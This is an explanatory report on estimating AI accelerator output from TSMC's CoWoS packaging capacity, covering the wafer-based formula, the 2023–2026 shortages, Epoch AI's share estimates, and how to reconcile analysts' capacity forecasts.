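# Estimating AI chip production from advanced packaging capacity

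## What advanced packaging is and why forecasters count it

An AI accelerator is a chip that companies use to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Although sold as one chip, it contains one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) beside stacks of fast memory, with very fine wiring between them. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that connects these parts densely enough for them to work as a single device.

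Almost every high-end accelerator goes through CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), an advanced packaging process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Analysts collect reports of how many wafers a month TSMC can put through CoWoS and how much of that capacity each chip designer has booked, then estimate how many accelerators each designer can make. They use this indirect method because the companies involved publish so little production data.

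### From wafer to finished accelerator

Production starts with logic wafers, round slices of silicon 300 mm across on which a foundry prints many logic dies at once. Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung among the foundries that produce its wafers, though its main AI GPUs of recent years have come from TSMC. Testing a finished wafer and cutting it into dies takes roughly one to four weeks, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. TSMC also makes logic wafers in Arizona, but these are flown to Taiwan because all its packaging lines are there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

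High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, comes from other companies. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a controller die, with vertical wires running through them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and Nvidia buys from all of them. Packaging can't begin until the stacks arrive, so a late memory delivery holds up an accelerator just as a missing logic die does.

HBM is fast because it has many connections, but these also make it hard to attach. According to Patel, Xie and Wong's *AI Capacity Constraints* (2023), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, each HBM stack then in use had a data path 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times that of an ordinary DDR5 memory module. A circuit board cannot carry that many short connections so close together, so the dies and the memory sit on an interposer, a thin wired layer that passes signals between them. TSMC makes interposers side by side on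 300 mm packaging wafers, which are separate from logic wafers of the same diameter.

In CoWoS assembly, TSMC mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposers. After being cut from its wafer, each interposer goes onto a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI GPU of 2023 and 2024, has one 814 mm² logic die with six memory positions around it. In the common version, five positions hold working memory and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for structural support. When a package fails, its logic die and memory are scrapped too.

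TSMC also tests devices at its packaging plants. Epoch AI assumes it takes about eight weeks to get from the start of CoWoS to a finished accelerator, including final assembly and testing. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and pack Nvidia's final products. Custom chips like the TPU also involve a design partner, such as Broadcom, which places the orders with TSMC.

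### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

Two variants of CoWoS matter for counting AI chips, and they differ in the interposer. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. Lithography machines can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, an area called one reticle, so TSMC stitches several exposures together to make a larger sheet. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives a maximum of 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm². Patel and colleagues noted that a silicon interposer only 100 microns thick may crack or peel as its area increases.

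CoWoS-L gets around the problem by using silicon only where the wiring must be densest. Small silicon bridges sit inside a moulded layer, and coarser copper wiring makes the remaining connections. The first CoWoS-L product, at 3.5 reticles, has been in volume production since 2024. Epoch AI assigns CoWoS-S to Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives), TPUs, and AMD's and Amazon's accelerators. It assigns CoWoS-L to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which puts two large logic dies in each package.

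Packages have kept growing. TSMC is now mass-producing them at 5.5 reticles with yields above 98%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, and plans to pass 14 reticles by 2029. Fewer large packages fit on each wafer, so TSMC could double its wafer output without coming close to doubling its package output. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for at most 26 interposers of 2,700 mm² but only 14 of 5.5 reticles, and the actual counts are lower because the round edge wastes some of the area.

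### The H100 shortage of 2023

Few people outside the industry had reason to follow packaging capacity before 2023. Then ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for GPUs, and in July 2023 Patel and colleagues reported that the H100 would stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024, even though Nvidia was working towards more than 400,000 a quarter.

Logic wafers were plentiful, even though the logic die is the most advanced part of the package. Sales of PCs and smartphones had slumped, and TSMC was running the relevant production lines at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC stored them, almost finished, in what the industry calls a die bank. AI chips, however, already made up most of the demand for CoWoS and HBM, and had used up the spare capacity for both by the first quarter of 2023. By late July, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*,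 called CoWoS the primary limiting factor and expected GPU shortages through the second quarter of 2024.

An estimate based on logic wafers that summer would have included many H100s that had not yet been made. Packaging wafers were a better guide because TSMC had no spare packaging capacity to build up a surplus of them.

Patel and colleagues also explained why forecasters could use one process, CoWoS, to estimate production across the industry. All advanced accelerators use HBM, and almost everything with HBM went through CoWoS, so virtually all leading data-center GPUs had to pass through TSMC's packaging lines. They noted an exception for some Baidu accelerators, which Samsung packaged. This argument about coverage still holds fairly well, but the argument about scarcity describes 2023, and forecasters have to check it again for every later period.

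### Who publishes what, and who wants the number

Companies mostly don't share their production figures, and TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity in wafers. It has told investors that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025, according to a report in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. To convert those growth rates into wafers, forecasters need a starting figure, which has to come from analysts and the trade press.

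Chip designers don't disclose much more. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has made, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip sales. Nvidia occasionally gives totals, but they can be misread. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments outside China through October at 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. For Blackwell, Nvidia's newest and most powerful line, he was counting dies, two to a package, so the number of accelerators was 3 million.

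Forecasters of AI computing power estimate chip production because the supply of chips limits how much AI developers can train and run. They also use packaging capacity to check other methods. For example, if an estimate based on sales revenue implies more CoWoS wafers than TSMC could have processed, it contains an error. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists such cross-checks among the purposes of its data.

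Investors also want packaging estimates. In 2023, SemiAnalysis offered its paying subscribers unit estimates for each CoWoS customer. Interest continued into October 2026, when Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* repeated a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC was short of CoWoS capacity and preparing to raise prices by 10% to 20%. The article also gave the latest moves in TSMC's and Nvidia's shares.

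Government officials have had a use for the number since January 2026, when the United States began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications.

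The second condition has no obvious test. "Foundry capacity" might mean logic wafers alone, but the Bureau of Industry and Security used a broader phrase in its announcement, "global semiconductor production capacity", which seems to include packaging. If packaging is the scarce step, the test depends on how many CoWoS wafers the Chinese order uses and who would otherwise have had them. Even a good count wouldn't fully settle that, because the H200 uses CoWoS-S and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, so the answer also depends on how easily TSMC can convert capacity between the two.

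### The basic formula

The whole method fits on one line:

accelerators = packaging wafers × designer's share × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Forecasters usually get the first term by adding up reported monthly wafer capacity over the period, which assumes that the reports are accurate and that TSMC kept its lines full. For the designer's share, they assume that the bookings in analysts' reports match what the designer received and that all of it went into accelerators. To calculate packages per wafer, they need to know the size of the interposer and, where a designer makes several accelerators, the mix. For packaging yield, the fraction of packages that work after assembly, they assume that past experience with the process holds for the current product. They also assume that enough logic dies and HBM arrive to fill every package, which makes packaging the binding constraint, the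 input that limits how many chips TSMC can finish.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that TSMC processes 10,000 packaging wafers in a month, a designer has half of them, 20 packages fit on each wafer, and 95% of the packages work. The designer gets 10,000 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.95 = 95,000 accelerators. Because the terms are multiplied, modest errors in the same direction compound. If the wafer count, the designer's share and the packages per wafer are each 10% too high, the estimate is 33% too high.

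An early use of the method overestimated the number of GPUs per wafer. In 2023 the Dutch technology site Tweakers published *TSMC wil capaciteit geavanceerde packaging verhogen wegens vraag naar AI-chips*, which passed on a report that TSMC had promised Nvidia 10,000 extra CoWoS wafers that year. It assumed about sixty A100s or H100s per wafer and so estimated 600,000 more GPUs. Sixty is roughly the number of dies on a logic wafer, but a packaging wafer yields fewer GPUs because each interposer also has to hold memory. The H100's logic die and six 11 mm × 11 mm memory positions cover about 1,540 mm², excluding gaps. Fewer than 46 such packages could fit on a 300 mm wafer even if no area were wasted, so the promised wafers could not have produced more than about 460,000 GPUs.

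Epoch AI runs the formula backwards. It divides an estimate of chips produced by packages per wafer and by yield to get the number of wafers needed, then compares that number with reported capacity. The result still depends on package size and yield.

### What the result counts

The formula gives production, the number of working packages that TSMC has assembled. An accelerator is shipped later, when it goes to a customer, and deployed later still, when it is running in a data center. When production is growing fast, these delays alone can make the three totals differ widely, because TSMC now packages more chips each month than it did when the chips now reaching customers were packaged. Shipment can also be held up. In April 2025, the United States restricted exports of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for China, which left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 that it had produced but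 could not ship there without a license. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data are meant to count shipped chips, those delivered and ready to install, and Epoch AI warns that these may take further time to come online.

A new accelerator model may do several times the work of an old one, so forecasters also convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. It uses the "dense" rating, which leaves out the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. Google's TPU v7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

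These are specifications on paper, and real performance can differ. The H200, for instance, has the same peak rating as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. It counts as one H100-equivalent even though it is better for many jobs.

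## Checking that packaging is what limits output

TSMC can't finish an accelerator with a part missing, so the scarcest input sets the total:

accelerators = the smallest number that logic wafers, HBM, packaging, substrates or testing would allow

The packaging formula gives only one of these numbers. Unless packaging is what limits output and TSMC's packaging lines are full, that number is an upper bound, and real output may be well below it.

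Take again the designer with 5,000 packaging wafers a month, 20 packages on each and a packaging yield of 95%. Suppose its accelerator holds two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and that it has these supplies for the month, all invented:

| Input | Supply for the month | Packages this covers | Working accelerators at 95% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 240,000 good dies | 120,000 | 114,000 |
| HBM | 640,000 stacks | 80,000 | 76,000 |
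| Packaging | 5,000 wafers | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Substrates | 110,000 | 110,000 | 104,500 |
| Testing | time for 90,000 packages | 90,000 | 85,500 |

The designer gets 76,000 accelerators and leaves a fifth of its packaging capacity unused. A forecast based only on packaging would be 95,000, which is 25% too high. If TSMC gave the designer 10% more packaging wafers, that forecast would rise to 104,500, but output would not change. If the memory makers delivered 800,000 stacks instead, output would rise only to 85,500, because testing would then be the limit.

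Stockpiles make it harder to tell which input limits output. A designer with spare dies in a die bank, as Nvidia had in 2023, can finish more accelerators in a quarter than that quarter's logic wafers would allow, so a shortage of logic wafers may take months to reduce output. The supply of each input therefore has to include what the designer has already stored.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

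Epoch AI has estimated what share of the world's supply of CoWoS wafers, logic wafers and HBM went to the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). It starts from its estimates of how many chips each company sold, adds chips built but not yet sold, and dates each batch to the weeks when it would have used the inputs. It then uses the packaging formula in reverse to calculate CoWoS wafers, calculates logic wafers and HBM in a similar way, and divides each total by an estimate of world supply.

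Epoch AI estimates CoWoS supply from analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers (the company's two main recent manufacturing generations) by estimated prices of about $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, respectively, then scales up the result on the assumption that TSMC makes about 90% of such wafers. It measures HBM supply in dollars, using a world market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

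Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation with randomly chosen values. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI does this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. In an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI drew each value independently, which can make the range too narrow if the real errors tend to shift the result in the same direction.

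On these estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters, as TSMC expanded quickly. The share of HBM they bought rose from 64–68% through 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

Much of the change came from Nvidia's newer chips. The B300, a late Blackwell model, has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in the H100, so 18 H100s use as much memory as five B300s. Starting in December 2024, US export restrictions also cut China's purchases of HBM, which left more for the American designers.

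Logic wafers looked plentiful by comparison. The four designers used about 7% of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined.

The packaging method therefore works best for the winter of 2024–25, when chip designers were using nearly every CoWoS wafer TSMC could process. By late 2025, HBM looks like the tighter limit, so packaging capacity is safer to use as an upper bound on chip production than as an estimate of it.

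That second judgement is less certain than the percentages suggest. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed tight for Blackwell. The line for the most important chips could therefore have been full even though the combined share was 85%. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, a digest of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, describes capacity as still very tight in both logic and advanced packaging, while Epoch AI's figures for that time leave about 15% of CoWoS unaccounted for.

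### Why two versions give different shares

Epoch AI has published two figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS in 2025, first over 90% and later about 87%. Most of the difference seems to come from how Epoch matched chips to supply in each case.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Logic made before shipment by | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| CoWoS and HBM used before shipment by | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
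| CoWoS supply | 580,000–625,000 wafers | about 644,000 wafers |
| Advanced logic supply | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 3.8 million wafers |
| HBM supply | $31.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Four designers' share of CoWoS | over 90% | about 87% |
| Their share of HBM | over 90% | about 90% |
| Their share of advanced logic | about 12% | about 10% |

Epoch AI's earlier version took the chips produced in 2025 and moved the supply window back to match them, which for CoWoS meant roughly November 2024 to autumn 2025. The later version kept supply in calendar quarters and moved the chips' demand back instead. Because capacity was growing fast, a window that starts two months earlier holds fewer wafers.

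The later CoWoS total in the table follows from another of Epoch AI's estimates, that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of supply. The four designers' 87% share of that total is about 560,000 wafers, which would be 90–97% of the earlier supply range. The change of window alone is therefore enough to turn "about 87%" into "over 90%".

This reconciliation is only rough, because Epoch AI also changed its demand-side assumptions. For example, it now assumes that 70% of Nvidia's unfinished chips had already reached packaging, up from 50%.

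The logic lag changed partly because the later version counts a wafer when TSMC completes it, to match the revenue figures behind the supply estimate. The lag is still stated inconsistently, as 12 weeks in the FAQ and 10 in the methodology. This makes little difference for logic, where the share is near a tenth either way. It matters more for CoWoS, where a few percentage points can be the difference between full capacity and spare capacity.

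### What the unexplained share contains

Epoch AI puts whatever capacity the four designers did not use into a row called "Other". In 2025 this row held 13% of CoWoS capacity, about 84,000 wafers. Some of that capacity may have stood idle, but the row also includes chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, as well as stocks held by manufacturing partners and errors in the model.

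Idle capacity can hardly explain the leftover logic and HBM, because Epoch AI bases those two supply figures on sales, which means somebody bought the wafers and the memory. In the fourth quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, about $2.65 billion worth, did not go to the four designers. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the export restrictions took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. The leftover share fell to 15% in the following quarter.

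CoWoS is different because its supply figure is a capacity, and capacity can go unused. If the whole 13% was idle in 2025, multiplying total capacity by packages per wafer would overestimate the year's production by about 15%. If other designers used all of that capacity, the total would be right, and the only mistake would be crediting their packages to the big four. Epoch AI expects a mixture of the two, with some capacity unused while TSMC was bringing up new lines.

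The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers used more CoWoS than existed in almost none of the simulations, and more HBM than existed in about 5% of them. For the first quarter of 2025, a meaningful share of the simulations had CoWoS use above 100% of capacity, which is impossible. The 99% figure for that quarter is best read as "about full", since a small error in timing or capacity would move it by several points.

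A low share doesn't prove that an input is plentiful, either. The four designers used a tenth of advanced logic wafers, but other customers may have been using all the rest. A low share does mean there is room to take capacity from someone else. If phone and PC makers had given up a ninth of their wafers in 2025, the AI designers could have doubled theirs.

### The shortages of 2026

That room shrank quickly once accelerators moved to 3 nm. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process from the 5 nm family, but its successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm, as do Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's recent TPUs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimated that AI chips, including processors and networking chips, would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It also forecast that the 3 nm lines would run above their rated capacity in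 the second half of 2026. Epoch AI's figure of a tenth does not reveal this pressure on 3 nm capacity because it pools 3 nm with 5 nm.

Chiam and colleagues also calculated that moving 5% of the 3 nm logic wafers meant for smartphones to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, or about 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. They added that those chips would still need memory and packaging.

Memory was their next constraint. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Ordinary memory had become so expensive that its profit margins were close to or above those on HBM, so memory makers had lost their usual reason to favour HBM. By October, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026), SK Hynix's managers were predicting that demand for memory would exceed supply until 2030.

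Chiam and colleagues were less concerned about packaging, describing CoWoS as tight but easing. They argued that TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the 3 nm shortage, since packaging lines are no use without logic dies.

Four months later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a different account. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". An analyst had asked about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, and Wei said he welcomed it because it would help TSMC sell more logic wafers. This is good evidence that packaging was a limit for at least some customers, because TSMC would have little reason to welcome a rival's packaging unless its customers had, or could get, more dies than it could package.

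But Wei also described a shortage of logic chips. When asked how far demand for chips at 3 nm and below exceeded supply, he said only that the gap was very big. He added that TSMC shifts its spending towards whichever equipment is the bottleneck, sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging.

The two accounts can both be right, because different chips face different limits. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026, and a shortage of 3 nm wafers does not directly limit production of Blackwell's logic dies. Packaging or memory could limit Blackwell while 3 nm wafers limit Rubin and the newer TPUs. Applying one packaging figure to all of TSMC's customers may therefore give a close estimate for one customer and a large overestimate for another.

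New 3 nm factories are also not expected to bring much relief before 2027. TSMC plans to start production at a new one in Tainan in the first half of that year and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter, according to a report on its October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Another factory in Tainan and one in Japan are to follow in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which eases the 3 nm shortage but reduces 5 nm capacity.

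Testing has also become a constraint. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. At seven times the test time, testers that could check 70,000 Hopper GPUs in a month would check 10,000 Rubins. TSMC confirmed in July that testers were in short supply. New equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six before, according to Tom's Hardware.

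The substrate under the package can also limit output. udn's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects shortages in 2027 to centre on high-end substrates, the special glass cloth that keeps them from warping, circuit boards with many layers, and HBM. Packages are getting larger and their substrates need more layers, so each accelerator uses more of these materials. Nvidia is also said to be considering versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory, which would let it make more accelerators from the same amount of HBM. This would make little sense if packaging were the only thing in short supply.

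CoWoS is still among the reported shortages. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were in short supply. In October, TSMC's finance chief said that CoWoS demand remained strong and that the company would work to provide enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The reported plan to raise CoWoS prices also suggests scarcity, but Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may also charge 5–10% more for advanced logic wafers in 2027, so prices alone don't show whether packaging or wafers are in shorter supply.

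For late 2026, it is therefore safest to treat a packaging estimate as an upper bound on chip production. The bound may not be far above actual output, because if TSMC sizes its packaging lines to the logic wafers it expects to have, large amounts of CoWoS capacity shouldn't stand idle for long. But that depends on TSMC's planning, and a shortage of memory or testers could still leave packaging capacity unused.

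### A test for any quarter

1. Find the right weeks and the right line. Chips that ship in one quarter mostly went through packaging about eight weeks earlier. Check the variant of CoWoS they use, since the other may have been half empty.
2. Look for what was piling up. Stocks of logic dies alongside full packaging lines point to packaging, as in 2023. Idle packaging lines point to a shortage of something else.
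3. Convert the other inputs into accelerators, as in the table of invented supplies above. HBM is the most important one to check, because the amount in each package has grown so much.
4. Ask whether one more packaging wafer would have meant more finished accelerators that quarter. If the evidence says yes, use the packaging figure as an estimate. If it says no, or is unclear, use it as a maximum and look for the lower limit.

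## Estimating total capacity and each customer's share

Forecasters take the wafer count and the customer's share, the first two terms of the packaging formula, from other people's estimates. The main risk is combining two estimates that measure different things.

### Where the figures come from

Equipment suppliers have the closest view of TSMC's expansion because they sell it the machines for its packaging lines and know how many it has ordered and when it wants them. TSMC also tells them its plans well ahead. TechPowerUp reported that by October 2024 TSMC had given them its machine requirements for 2026. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that TSMC gave them its forecast for 2027 in early 2026. A supplier that knows how fast the machines run can work out how many wafers they can process a month. It can't easily see whether TSMC keeps the machines busy, and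 it mostly has to infer whose chips they process.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm, publishes much of what these suppliers say. Its researchers also estimate each customer's demand. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, runs a separate news service that summarizes other outlets, so a number on its site may come from another outlet.

Bank analysts produce the most detailed tables. Morgan Stanley's *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026) estimates wafers by customer, packaging company and type of CoWoS. It relies on "Asian supply chain checks", which probably means the analysts talked to some of the same companies that talk to DIGITIMES. The advantage of such a table is that its shares and totals come from the same set of estimates.

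Several reports of a number may all go back to one source. In late 2025, DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* drew on equipment suppliers. The American site Wccftech repeated the story with a figure of 800,000–850,000 wafers for 2026 (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* took the same figure from the Chinese site Mydrivers. Three other reports also share a single capacity estimate, which Tom's Hardware took from TrendForce in October and Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* took from Tom's Hardware.

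A number can also seem more or less certain depending on which outlet reports it. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed that figure to "market chatter". On the same day, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed DIGITIMES's Chinese report, which credited equipment makers citing information from TSMC.

Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when they use different methods. Epoch AI's sales-based estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 was 187,000 wafers, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI estimated 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan 52,000. Epoch AI's figure for total capacity is less independent, because it comes from TrendForce and SemiWiki, an industry site.

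### From a year-end rate to a year's wafers

Most reports give monthly capacity at the end of a year. TSMC adds machines throughout the year, so it has that much capacity only at the end. The usual correction is linear interpolation, which assumes that capacity grows by the same amount every month:

wafers in the year = 12 × (monthly rate at the start + monthly rate at the end) ÷ 2

Epoch AI puts capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Averaging the midpoints, 37,500 and 70,000, gives 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve instead gives 840,000, an overestimate of 30%. The overestimate would be about 5% if capacity grew by a tenth during the year, and 33% if it doubled.

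The 645,000 estimate is also uncertain. The low ends of both ranges give 600,000 and the high ends give 690,000. The timing of the new lines matters even more. The year's total would have been about 548,000 if capacity had stayed at 37,500 until July and then climbed steadily to 70,000, or about 743,000 if it had climbed to 70,000 by July and stayed there. A reliable mid-year figure would rule out much of that range.

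Still, other evidence supports the central figure. Chan and colleagues put worldwide demand at 690,000 wafers in 2025, with at least 37,000 of them going to companies other than TSMC. That leaves at most 653,000 for TSMC.

Interpolation works less well for 2024. Interpolating between Epoch AI's midpoints gives 312,000 wafers, but Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's 187,000 wafers were 53.4% of supply, which implies a total of about 350,000. TSMC may have added capacity early in the year, or the starting figure of 13,000–16,000 may be too low.

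The table gives monthly capacity at the end of each year. Chan and colleagues' figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, and so is Epoch AI's figure for 2026.

| Year-end | TSMC, Epoch AI | TSMC, Chan and colleagues | Other companies, Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
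| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | – | 165,000 | 80,000 |

### Competing figures for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts of TSMC's capacity have changed a lot within a year. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and thought a shortage was unlikely. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports a much higher forecast from an unnamed Taiwanese broker by February 2026. UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports that the broker raised its 2027 figure in June. Other estimates came from Zeng (2026) at the research firm IDC, investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), and the Japanese bank Mizuho, as reported by the Taiwanese site TechNews.

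| Published | Source | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | – |
| February 2026 | Broker, via UDN | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| March 2026 | Zeng | 125,000 | – |
| May 2026 | Chan and colleagues | 120,000 | 165,000 |
| June 2026 | Same broker, via UDN | – | 180,000 |
| June 2026 | Investors, via TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 | – |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, via TechNews | 140,000 | – |
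| July 2026 | Equipment makers, via Eastmoney | over 130,000 | about 200,000 |
| October 2026 | China Times, via Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | over 200,000 |
| October 2026 | Industry estimates, via Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 |

The figure of 106,000 wafers a month looks out of place among the later figures. It may be an average for 2026, since a steady rise from 70,000 to 140,000 averages 105,000. In that case, TSMC could process about 1.27 million wafers that year. If 106,000 is the year-end rate, the total is 1.06 million. The 227,000 figure is probably a year-end target, because an average that high would require TSMC to finish 2027 at about 324,000 a month, far above any forecast in the table.

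A reasonable central estimate of capacity at the end of 2026 is 130,000 wafers per month. Interpolating linearly from 70,000 at the start of the year gives 1.2 million wafers for 2026. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers per month by the end of 2027, that year's total would be 1.98 million wafers; if it reaches 227,000, the total would be 2.14 million.

A TSMC forecast provides a rough check on the 2027 figures. In May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Five years of 80% growth from Chan and colleagues' 10,000 wafers a month gives about 189,000. This result depends on the accuracy of that starting figure, but it is closer to the estimates around 200,000 than to the bank's 165,000.

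Planned capacity can still arrive late. When DIGITIMES reported the 200,000 target in July 2026, TSMC had not yet divided the equipment orders among suppliers. Machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive, so any ordered that month would come in February 2027 at the earliest. Some people in the market hoped for 240,000–260,000 a month by the end of 2027, but two months after the DIGITIMES report, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028.

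Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. A report in October 2024 forecast 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, about 10,000 more than later estimates of what TSMC reached. The equipment makers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026, well below the level they now expect.

### Capacity, bookings, demand and output

News reports often use these terms interchangeably, but they mean different things:

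- **Installed capacity** is what the machines already in place could process, such as the 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.
- **Planned capacity** is what TSMC intends to have later, such as 200,000 a month in 2027.
- **A booking**, or allocation, is the number of wafers TSMC has reserved for a customer.
- **Demand** is the number of wafers customers would need to make all the chips they want.
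- **Output** is the number of wafers TSMC actually processes.

The packaging formula depends on TSMC's output, which nobody outside the company can observe directly. Forecasters usually substitute installed capacity, which overstates output if some lines are idle, as may have happened later in 2025.

Booked capacity can move from one customer to another before TSMC processes the wafers. According to Wccftech, Morgan Stanley said in an earlier note that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because demand for their chips was weak, which let Nvidia convert it to CoWoS-L. An estimate based on the original bookings would have been too high for AMD and Broadcom and too low for Nvidia. Early bookings are especially uncertain. In February 2026, the Taiwanese broker said it was too soon to discuss customers' 2027 shares because TSMC usually settles them around June.

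Adding up every customer's demand overstates output whenever there is a shortage. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and that the gap would narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. If those percentages are shares of demand, the overstatement would be about 25% at first and about 11% at the end of the year.

### Checking AMD's share

Dividing a customer's wafer count by its share gives an estimate of the total, if both figures come from the same source. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD would take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia a smaller one, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives the forecast figures for AMD as 130,000 wafers in 2026, around 9% of the total, and 530,000 in 2027, roughly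 20%. About half of the 2027 wafers would be for server processors, not accelerators.

2026: 130,000 ÷ 0.09 = 1.44 million wafers

2027: 530,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.65 million wafers

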